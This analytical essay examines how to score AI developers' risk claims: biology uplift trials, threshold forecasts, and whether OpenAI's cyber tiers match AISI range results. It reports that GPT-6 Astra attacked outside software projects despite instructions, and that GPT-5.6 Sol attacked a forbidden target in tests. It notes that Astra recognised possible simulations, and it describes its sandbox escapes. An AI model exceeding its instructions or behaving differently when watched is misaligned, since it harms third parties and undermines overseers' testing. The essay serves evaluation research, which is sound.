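The people and the comparison match fairly well, but the models match less well because Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models they provided. Participants had o3, which SecureBio judged about equal to the agent on tasks that needed little searching. They also had GPT-5, but only for the last 12 of the 39 sessions. OpenAI treated the "thinking" version of GPT-5 as High on the same precautionary grounds.

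The tasks were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project. But they had fixed hours, a deadline and only four hours of training in how to use AI models. OpenAI expects an attacker would have to keep using a model for weeks or months.

The small number of successes is a bigger problem. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only 6.6 per cent of the internet group did. By the researchers' later calculation, this gave the trial about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling them from 5/71 to 10/71 would raise the success rate from 6.6 to 12.3 per cent. The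 trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to 17.4 per cent.

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models, used by people with little practice, improved success on a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6 times. Whether this rules out a High rating depends on how much help counts as "meaningful", which OpenAI's framework does not quantify.

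### Computer-based tests and newer models

Zhang and colleagues studied models from the same period and found a much larger effect. Their participants answered difficult biology questions and completed design tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study had only 57 participants, and the ten who answered the written questions alternated between having AI and not having it instead of being assigned at random.

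One of the tests was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, and novices using AI averaged 28 per cent. The latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The article also cited a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

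These results show capability, and those of Zhang and colleagues show uplift in answering questions. Many people attribute the weaker laboratory results to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. If they are right, a novice with excellent written advice would still fail in the laboratory. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the need for tacit knowledge is a weak defence, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

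*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from a project by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, suggests another explanation for the trial's result. It reanalyzes the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice held people back in 2025, newer models may help novices more, which is a reason to expect a different result from a trial of those models. But more accurate advice is still a measure of capability, and the improvement is not evidence about High status in July 2025, because the newer models did not yet exist.

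### Choosing the outcome before seeing the results

A scorer who has already seen all these results can find one to support almost any verdict. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise designers of safety tests to start from a specific threat, identify the abilities that matter most to an attacker, and set the level at which those abilities become dangerous. They want experts to agree on that level while designing the test, because a dispute at that stage does far less damage than one over the final results.

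A scorer can turn this advice into a rule. Before looking at any results, the scorer uses the developer's wording to write down who is supposed to do what, with which model, and compared with what. The primary outcome is the one that matches the most of these elements. If two match equally well, the scorer uses the one that researchers registered in advance. The scorer also sets a threshold for the smallest effect that would count. The claim is confirmed if the whole 95 per cent interval lies above the threshold, refuted if all of it lies below, and undecided otherwise.

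Under the rule, the outcome used to test the claim that mid-2025 models were High in biology is completion of the core laboratory tasks, because the threshold is about novices making something physical. The table applies three possible cutoffs to that outcome and to two others that a scorer might have preferred.

| Outcome | Ratio, AI to no AI (95% interval) | Bar: any improvement | Bar: 2 times | Bar: 3 times |
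|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the core laboratory tasks | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Undecided | Undecided | Refuted |
| Success on a typical laboratory task, pooled | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Undecided | Undecided | Refuted |
| Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Confirmed | Confirmed | Undecided |

If a doubling counts as meaningful help, the primary laboratory outcome leaves the claim undecided, while the computer-based tasks would confirm it. If only a tripling counts, the laboratory outcome refutes the claim and the computer-based tasks leave it undecided. The wording of the threshold gives a reason to prefer the laboratory outcome, but no basis for choosing between a doubling and a tripling.

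The threshold also has to be reachable. In cell culture, 62.5 per cent of the regular attenders without AI succeeded, so even a 100 per cent success rate with AI would have been only 1.6 times as high. A threshold that required the rate to double would have been impossible to meet.

Choosing the outcome afterwards also makes false positives more likely. Hong and colleagues tested one primary outcome and four secondary ones. If AI made no difference and five independent tests each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A scorer free to pick any of the five outcomes could then report a false positive as the result.

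A scorer who fixes the primary outcome early can still revise it for practical reasons, provided that the results are unseen. After the trial ended, for example, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because their own staff could not do better with the small quantities of DNA participants had received. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they learned which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

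## Forecasts that a threshold would soon be crossed

Threshold forecasts should be the easiest risk statements to check, because the developer commits itself in advance and its models later either cross the threshold or don't. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic forecast three crossings between them, and each followed within five months. But none of the forecasts gave a date, and the company that made each forecast also announced that it had come true. In 2026 OpenAI reached two further thresholds, including its first Critical rating, apparently without having forecast either.

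### The record so far

The table compares each forecast with what the same developer later declared. A precautionary classification counts as a crossing, because one followed each of the three successful forecasts.

| Forecast | Threshold | Wording | What the developer then declared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | OpenAI, High in biology | "in the near future" | ChatGPT agent treated as High, 17 July 2025 | 142 |
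| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI, High in biology | "in the near future" | The same | 92 |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI, High in biology | "upcoming AI models" | The same | 29 |
| 19 November 2025 | OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | "in the near future" | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, 5 February 2026 | 78 |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | "in the near future" | The same | 49 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, ASL-3 | "substantial probability" for the next model | Claude Opus 4 released under ASL-3, 22 May 2025 | 87 |
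| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, first critical level in cybersecurity | Possible within a few months | Gemini 3 Pro still below it, November 2025 | More than 150 |

OpenAI's biology forecast began with deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the internet in many steps and writes a report. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated the model Medium, one tier below High on the scale the company then used, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help to novices too. A version without the final safety training scored up to 62 per cent on virology questions from SecureBio, 21 points above the older GPT-4o. However, deep research scored at most 28 per cent on finding errors in laboratory protocols, compared with a median of 42 per cent for PhD scientists.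 OpenAI based its forecast as much on the trend as on these scores, expecting "current trends of rapidly increasing capability to continue".

Two months later, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* repeated the forecast and found both new models below High. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gave a third warning in June, again without a date. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems team, was slightly more specific in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), saying he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days after the June post. The agent belonged to the same family as o3, and SecureBio judged the two about equal on tasks that needed little searching, so the move from "below High" to "treated as High" may reflect a change in OpenAI's judgement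 more than a jump in ability.

The cybersecurity forecast first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), and OpenAI repeated the sentence a month later in its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI first said "near future" eleven weeks before the forecast came true, but a reader who knew only the December addendum would count seven weeks.

Anthropic came closest to making a forecast that an outsider could score. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3, the stricter set of protections in its policy at the time. This forecast gave a rough likelihood and specified a model rather than a date. Anthropic then released two models on the same day, putting Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not clearly rule out the need, and leaving Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2. The forecast came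 true for one of the two, which is probably enough, since the warning was meant to ensure that the protections would be ready.

Google DeepMind's case is different because its alert thresholds are designed to be reached before the critical levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for the first critical level in cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind thought it possible that a revised model would reach the critical level within a few months. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had also reached the alert threshold but remained below the critical level. This shows that an alert can come well before a crossing, though it doesn't refute the forecast, which said only that a crossing was possible.

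### Crossings that OpenAI did not forecast

Checking which forecasts came true will miss any threshold crossing that nobody forecast, so finding those requires starting from the crossings and looking for an earlier forecast of each.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from "the past few days". OpenAI cited its June 2025 biology post as an example of preparing early, but it did not cite any earlier forecast that a model would reach Critical. The announcement does not count as a forecast either, because it described an existing model. OpenAI found 25 days later that Astra met the threshold, which confirmed its suspicion about that model.

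The lack of warning matters more for Critical than for High. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, which is why OpenAI had to pause some of its work on Astra in August. A forecast in the spring could have given OpenAI time to build those safeguards first.

The other unforecast crossing was in AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, which makes it the first model at that level OpenAI has deployed externally. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not meet the threshold. A year earlier, in its summary of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI had ruled out High for both cybersecurity and self-improvement, but added a forecast only for cybersecurity. It did the same in December.

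Neither crossing was a complete surprise. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, thought the self-improvement result was to be expected given the model's capabilities. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive had also set a public goal of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026, which forecast something similar, though not in the framework's terms. Still, OpenAI appears to have forecast only two of the four threshold crossings it has announced under its current framework.

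### How soon is "soon"?

"In the near future" gives no deadline, so whether a forecast counts as correct depends on the deadline the reader chooses. The next table leaves out Google DeepMind, which said only that a threshold might be crossed.

| Deadline | Forecasts that came true in time | Counting only the first forecast for each threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 2 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| 90 days | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
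| 150 days | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

The same record can look like complete failure or complete success, depending on how it is scored. Repeating a forecast in every system card also improves a developer's score under a short deadline, because the last repetition before a crossing always looks well timed. The right-hand column avoids this by counting each threshold once.

OpenAI's first biology and cybersecurity forecasts would both have failed if "soon" meant "our next model". After the biology forecast, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which it rated below High in biology, and after the cybersecurity forecast it released GPT-5.2-Codex, which it rated below High in cybersecurity. This reading is stricter than OpenAI's wording justifies, but Anthropic set roughly the same standard for itself.

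Journalists tend to make vague forecasts more definite. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High. Axios reported this under the headline *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), which changed "could" to "likely". Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High, which counts against the headline. The first table leaves out OpenAI's post because it describes a planning assumption, which no result could have shown to be false.

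### The company that forecasts also keeps the score

All three successes depend on counting a model as having crossed a threshold when its developer could not rule that out. The forecasts were that models would cross the High threshold, but OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, and later GPT-5.3-Codex, as High only as a precaution.

A stricter test would count a forecast as correct only once OpenAI stated that a model met the threshold. In cybersecurity, that happened no later than 1 September 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra met the Critical threshold and so, by implication, the High one. That date is 286 days after the first forecast, instead of 78. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, states that both new models meet the High threshold. If OpenAI had made no such finding about an earlier model, the wait was 630 days instead of 142. That is about 21 months,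 which few people would call "the near future" in a field where a company may release several major models a year.

The forecasts are harder to credit because OpenAI's most direct evidence of a crossing is for the Critical tier, which it did not forecast. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them together to escape the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the host computer. For the two tiers it did forecast, OpenAI had a set of warning scores and some doubt about what they meant.

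Preparing for a crossing may also make a company readier to declare one. In the earlier example, a miss is 19 times as bad as needless safeguards, so the company applies safeguards when the chance of being above the threshold is at least 5 per cent. If it expects a crossing and builds half of the safeguards in advance, adding the rest needlessly is only half as bad, and the cut-off falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 19), or about 2.6 per cent. The company would now apply the label to a model with a 4 per cent chance of being above the threshold, which it would not have done without the forecast. This is sensible, but the forecast has then helped to cause the announcement that seems to confirm it.

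### A safe bet, and a better test

Even with firm deadlines and an independent judge, three correct forecasts would not show much skill if the thresholds were going to be crossed soon anyway. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. At that pace, someone who knew nothing about the models could have forecast that a threshold would soon be crossed and expected to be right.

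How strongly three correct forecasts suggest skill depends on the base rate. Let q be the probability that a developer crosses any given threshold within 150 days, regardless of what it said beforehand. A forecaster with no skill who always says "soon" will be right three times in a row with probability q³.

| Chance of a crossing within 150 days (q) | Chance of three hits with no skill (q³) |
|---|---|
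| 80% | 51% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 0.8% |

Three correct forecasts are impressive if crossings are rare, but about what chance would produce if crossings are common. Nobody knows how common they are (q), and these three cases can't be used to estimate it, because developers chose to make forecasts about thresholds that already looked close.

A better test compares two thresholds discussed in the same document. General progress affects both, so it can't explain why one arrives first. In February 2025 OpenAI forecast that High was near in biology, but for cybersecurity it said only that it was preparing for that tier. High followed in biology after 142 days and in cybersecurity after 345. In November 2025 OpenAI forecast High in cybersecurity but made no such forecast for self-improvement. High followed in cybersecurity after 78 days and in self-improvement after 363.

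In both pairs, the threshold that OpenAI called near was crossed well before the other. This is the best evidence in the record that its forecasts have predictive value, but there are only two comparisons, and OpenAI would have got both right one time in four by chance. OpenAI also declared all the crossings itself, and may have been quicker to use the High label in a category where it had already predicted a crossing.

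### METR's trend line

Extrapolating a measured trend avoids several of these problems. METR measures a model's time horizon. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its time horizon is two hours. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a review of that model's release, reports that METR measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, a new record and 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's. METR also extrapolated the trend in its report on the model. The trend line gives a predicted time horizon for every future date, and METR does not build the models it measures.

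The simplest version of such an extrapolation assumes a fixed doubling time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Starting from 162 minutes in November 2025, the forecast for four months later is

162 × 2^(4/7) ≈ 241 minutes

or about 4 hours. With a faster doubling time of four months, closer to the pace of recent years, it is 324 minutes, or 5.4 hours. METR's actual result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, was at least 16 hours. The slower forecast was too low by a factor of four and the faster one by a factor of three.

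Part of that gap comes from a change in METR's tasks. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new set, which METR introduced in January 2026. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained in the same proportion, the faster forecast becomes 8.4 hours, still only about half of the measured value. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is real, since METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours.

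Other forecasters had thought the November figure looked slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, commented at the time that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now expected its main events around 2030. Four months later, a simple trend line from the same data point proved far too cautious. Neither miss supports much of a conclusion, but both forecasts were specific enough to be shown wrong, unlike a forecast that something will happen "in the near future".

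OpenAI does not define its capability tiers in hours, so to turn METR's time-horizon trend into a threshold forecast, someone would have to establish what time horizon corresponds to, say, the work of a mid-career research engineer. People disagree about that.

### Dating a crossing

The day counts so far end on the date of an announcement, but a company may have crossed the threshold earlier. Developers test particular models at particular times, so a crossing can only be placed between the last model found below the threshold and the first one treated as above it. Statisticians call this interval censoring, and it also arises in medicine when a patient is healthy at one check-up and ill at the next.

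| Threshold | Last model below | First model treated as above | Crossing, in days after the first forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Between 0 and 87 |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Between 29 and 78 |
| OpenAI, High in biology | o3 | ChatGPT agent | Between 50 and 142 |
| Google DeepMind, first critical cyber level | Gemini 3 Pro | None by November 2025 | After 150 |

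The last row is right-censored because the forecast was still open when observation stopped, so the waiting time is known only to exceed 150 days. Results from later Gemini models would either extend that time or show that the threshold had been crossed. Leaving the row out would make crossings look quicker and more certain than they are, because the forecasts that take longest to come true are the most likely to be open at any given time. Counting the forecast as a failure would also be wrong. Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 is even more clearly an open forecast, because it depends partly on models the company has not yet built.

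A survival curve can use all four rows. It shows, for each number of days after the forecast, the share of thresholds that developers have not yet crossed. Since the exact crossing dates are unknown, the sketch below gives two versions. One assumes that each crossing happened on the day it was announced, and the other assumes that it happened as early as the tests allow.

| Days after the first forecast | Not yet crossed, using announcement dates | Not yet crossed, using earliest possible dates |
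|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 50% |
| 60 | 100% | 25% |
| 90 | 50% | 25% |
| 150 | 25% | 25% |

At 60 days, the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to all of them. More frequent tests would resolve this uncertainty by narrowing the intervals, but more thresholds would not.

Turnbull's estimator, the usual statistical method for such data, finds the curve that makes the observed intervals most likely. Here it places all three crossings between day 50 and day 78, the only period common to all three intervals. That range is narrow because of how these three intervals happen to overlap, and it is not evidence of how long "soon" usually lasts. The small sample leaves much more uncertainty than the range suggests. Three of the four cases crossed within 150 days, which is 75 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from 19 to 99 per cent. Even that interval assumes that the four cases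 are independent and of the same kind, although Google DeepMind's "possible" was a weaker forecast than the other three.

The ends of the intervals are uncertain for two reasons. First, companies use models internally before releasing them, so a crossing may come before any public test. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at High in self-improvement that it was deploying externally. Based on released models, that crossing falls in the 75 days between 3 September 2026, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and 17 November, but an internal model could have crossed earlier. Second, a developer's finding about a model can change even when the model hasn't. Astra may have had Critical cyber capability well before OpenAI said so on 1 September, since the company had spent part of August gathering more evidence. A record should therefore list the date of the model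 separately from the date of the verdict.

### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a more specific forecast than "soon". Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other developers. Companies must also explain their assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is.

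Suppose that in November 2025 OpenAI had estimated a 30 per cent chance of reaching High in cybersecurity within two months, 60 per cent within four and 90 per cent within a year. Readers could compare each figure with what happened, and compare a set of such estimates across companies and tiers with a survival curve. OpenAI would also have had to give an estimate for self-improvement, about which it said nothing, because the code requires one for at least the next tier up, even if no model has reached it. This requirement would help to reveal crossings that nobody expected.

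Under the code, each company still defines its own tiers and decides when a model has reached one, although it must give its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question those definitions and decisions. Signatories have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company could comply fully while sharing its estimated dates only with the regulator.

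## Do higher tiers go with stronger results?

Risk tiers don't include probabilities, so they can be tested only for discrimination, meaning whether models in higher tiers get stronger results. If OpenAI's cyber tiers are informative, models rated Critical should score higher than those rated High on later tests of cyberattack ability, and models rated High should score higher than those rated below High.

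### Measuring the agreement

The simplest kind of result is one that a model either achieves or doesn't, such as taking over a simulated network. For such a result, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen model that achieved it had a higher tier than a randomly chosen model that did not, with a shared tier counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every model that achieved the result had a higher tier than every model that did not, and 0.5 means that the tiers did no better than chance.

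If the results are scores, Kendall's tau-b is more suitable because it uses the whole ranking. It looks at every pair of models and counts the pairs where the higher-tier model also scored higher (C) and the pairs where it scored lower (D):

τ_b = (C − D)/√((N − T)(N − S))

N is the total number of pairs, T the number that share a tier, and S the number that share a score. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association.

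Suppose a developer puts three of its eight models in the top tier and the other five in the tier below, and an outside test then gives the three top-tier models the three highest scores. Of the 28 pairs of models, 13 share a tier, and in the other 15 the top-tier model scores higher, so tau-b is 15/√(15 × 28), or about 0.73. That is the highest value possible with this split, and it is below 1 because two tiers can't reproduce a ranking of eight scores. If the pass mark lay between the third- and fourth-highest scores, the AUC would be 1.

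### How often luck would do as well

A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce such an agreement. If the tiers had nothing to do with ability, the three top-tier labels would be equally likely to fall on any three of the eight models. There are 56 ways to choose three models from eight, and only one picks the three highest scorers, so the chance of a perfect ordering is 1 in 56, or 0.018. If the top-tier models instead came first, second and fourth, two of the 56 arrangements would be at least as good, and the chance would be 0.036. With five models, two of them in the top tier, even a perfect ordering would happen by chance 1 time in 10.

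The Cochran–Armitage trend test is for a success rate at each tier, and asks whether the rate rises from one tier to the next. Suppose testers run one model from each of three tiers 20 times. The model below High succeeds twice, the High model 6 times and the Critical model 12 times. Overall a third of the runs succeed, so if the tier made no difference each model could expect 6.67 successes. The test weights the tiers 0, 1 and 2 and adds up the differences:

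0 × (2 − 6.67) + 1 × (6 − 6.67) + 2 × (12 − 6.67) = 10

If there were no trend, this sum would have a mean of zero and a variance of (1/3)(2/3)(100 − 60²/60), or 8.89. Here 100 is the sum of the squared weights over all 60 runs, and the squared 60 is the sum of the weights. The standard deviation is 2.98, so the observed sum is 3.35 standard deviations from zero. A sum at least that far from zero would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

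That figure is misleading as evidence about tiers. The 60 runs show convincingly that these three models differ, but a developer who assigned the three tiers at random would still put the models in the right order one time in six. A study of tiers should therefore use the number of models, not the number of runs, as its sample size. The trend test is reliable only if each tier contains many models and the analysis accounts for repeated runs of the same model.

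### OpenAI's tiers and AISI's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the best independent results for OpenAI's cyber tiers. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models try to attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and faces no defenders. Zero Energy, which AISI announced in December 2026, is harder, with stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal.

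AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the number of runs and the token budget for most of the models in the table. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, so a token budget limits how long it can work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the GPT-5.5 result. A dash means AISI does not appear to have published a result.

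| Model | OpenAI's cyber tier | The Last Ones: longest runs | Runs finished | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below High | 10 runs, 10 million tokens | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | Below High | 5 runs, 100 million tokens | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High (precaution) | 5 runs, 100 million tokens | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 10 runs, 100 million tokens | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 10 runs, 100 million tokens | 3 | – |
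| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | – | – | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | – | – | Solved 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | – | – | Solved 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which notes that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 is the only OpenAI model in the table that finished. It had a higher tier than two of the other four models and the same tier as the remaining two, so the AUC is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 0.75. Three of the five models were rated High, so picking the finisher at random would give the same AUC three times in five. On Zero Energy, the AUC is 1 because both Critical models solved the range and the High model did not. With only three models, this would happen by luck one time in three. The chance of getting both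 results by luck is 3/5 × 1/3, or one in five. AISI's results match OpenAI's order as closely as they could, but there are too few models to rule out luck.

The comparisons on The Last Ones are also uneven. GPT-4o had a tenth of the token budget of the others, and AISI finds that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. The best-matched pair is GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with ten long runs each, but both are rated High. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex are in different tiers and had five long runs each, but neither finished. Five runs are too few to show much, since a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time, as GPT-5.5 did, would fail all five 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). On Zero Energy all three models faced the same range, but it is unclear from press accounts whether they had the same token budget.

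Counting completed steps would make better use of the failed runs. In April, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and its Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 without ever finishing a run. However, small changes to a model can matter as much as a change of tier. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs in that test, and a newer version with the same name later finished 6 of 10.

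No single range has been used to test models from all three tiers. AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models, and weaker models would probably all fail Zero Energy. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol on The Last Ones would help by linking the two halves of the table.

### The evidence behind Astra's Critical rating

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

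OpenAI replaced the capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench tests it had used for High because they had become too easy for its models by the time it published the Astra system card. OpenAI's own scores therefore can't show a steady rise across the three tiers either. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the replacements. It broke into 10 of 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, a set of challenges modelled on software like OpenAI's own, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks Astra's memory of published flaws may have inflated that score. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra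 again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The expert-led tests in which Astra escaped a browser's sandbox are more direct evidence, because they used real software. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and allowed it up to 64 subagents, or helper copies. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra escaped after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

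One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems, and an outside test gave less clear-cut results. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a test that uses real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Irregular may have given the model less time or fewer subagents than OpenAI's experts did, which would explain some of the difference.

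Zero Energy is a better match for the second route to Critical. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the models only an objective, and that they worked out new techniques when they got stuck. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The result came three months after OpenAI rated Astra, so it could not have influenced the rating.

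The results support the Critical rating but don't confirm it, partly because the range was easier than AISI intended. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and no security team was watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

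### A supply-chain test that measures something else

Another AISI result seems to fit OpenAI's tiers even better. AISI gave models a difficult security challenge in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, then watched whether they would attack outside software projects without being asked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which is rated Critical, completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which are both rated High.

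This test shouldn't count for or against the tiers, because it measures propensity, while the tiers concern capability. OpenAI's test of unrequested attacks produced the opposite order. OpenAI planted a second, forbidden target near some very hard challenges. With its normal safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. A scorer who accepted tests like these could make the tiers look perfectly right or perfectly wrong by choosing which test to count.

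The published figures for AISI's test also differ. In the system card of 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had shown this behaviour in 60 of 499 samples, or 12.0 per cent, and in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The press took the figure of 29.2 per cent from an account AISI published on 28 September. That figure can't be a simple share of the same 499 samples, since 145 attacks would be 29.1 per cent and 146 would be 29.3. AISI most likely ran more tests in between, since OpenAI mentioned in the system card that follow-up experiments were in progress. AISI may also have changed the scenarios or averaged across several of them. Until the counts behind the later figure are clear, a record should list the two results separately.

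Astra's rate is above zero in both sets of results, and AISI reports more frequent attack activity than in earlier OpenAI models. AISI's main reservation is that Astra often identified its setting as a possible simulation and might behave differently outside one.

### Newer models have higher tiers

The biggest problem with all these comparisons is that newer models tend to have both higher tiers and higher scores. In the AISI table, the newer model never scored lower than the older one in any comparison. The tiers could therefore match the results even if OpenAI had simply raised the tier every year or so.

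One solution is to compare only models released at about the same time. In this invented example, a developer releases four models in spring and four in autumn.

| Released | Scores of High models | Scores of models below High | Pairs in which the High model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 20 | 10, 25, 30 | 1 of 3 |
| Autumn | 50, 70, 80 | 60 | 2 of 3 |

Among models released in the same season, the High model scored higher in only 3 of the 6 pairs with different tiers, which is what chance would give. Across all eight models, it scored higher in 12 of 16 such pairs (75 per cent), because most of the High models came out in autumn, when all the scores were higher.

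Regression can make the same adjustment without discarding pairs. Ordinal regression suits results that fall into ordered groups, such as completing fewer than 16 steps of a range, 16 to 31, or all 32. The usual version is

log odds of reaching level k or higher = a_k + b × g + c × tier

where g is either the release date or a measure of general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one such measure. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles it by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. The constants a_k reflect how hard each level is to reach, and b is the effect of general ability. The important coefficient is c. If it is zero, the tier adds nothing to what g already shows. If it is 0.7, moving up one tier doubles the odds of reaching any given level among models of equal general ability, because e^0.7 is about 2.

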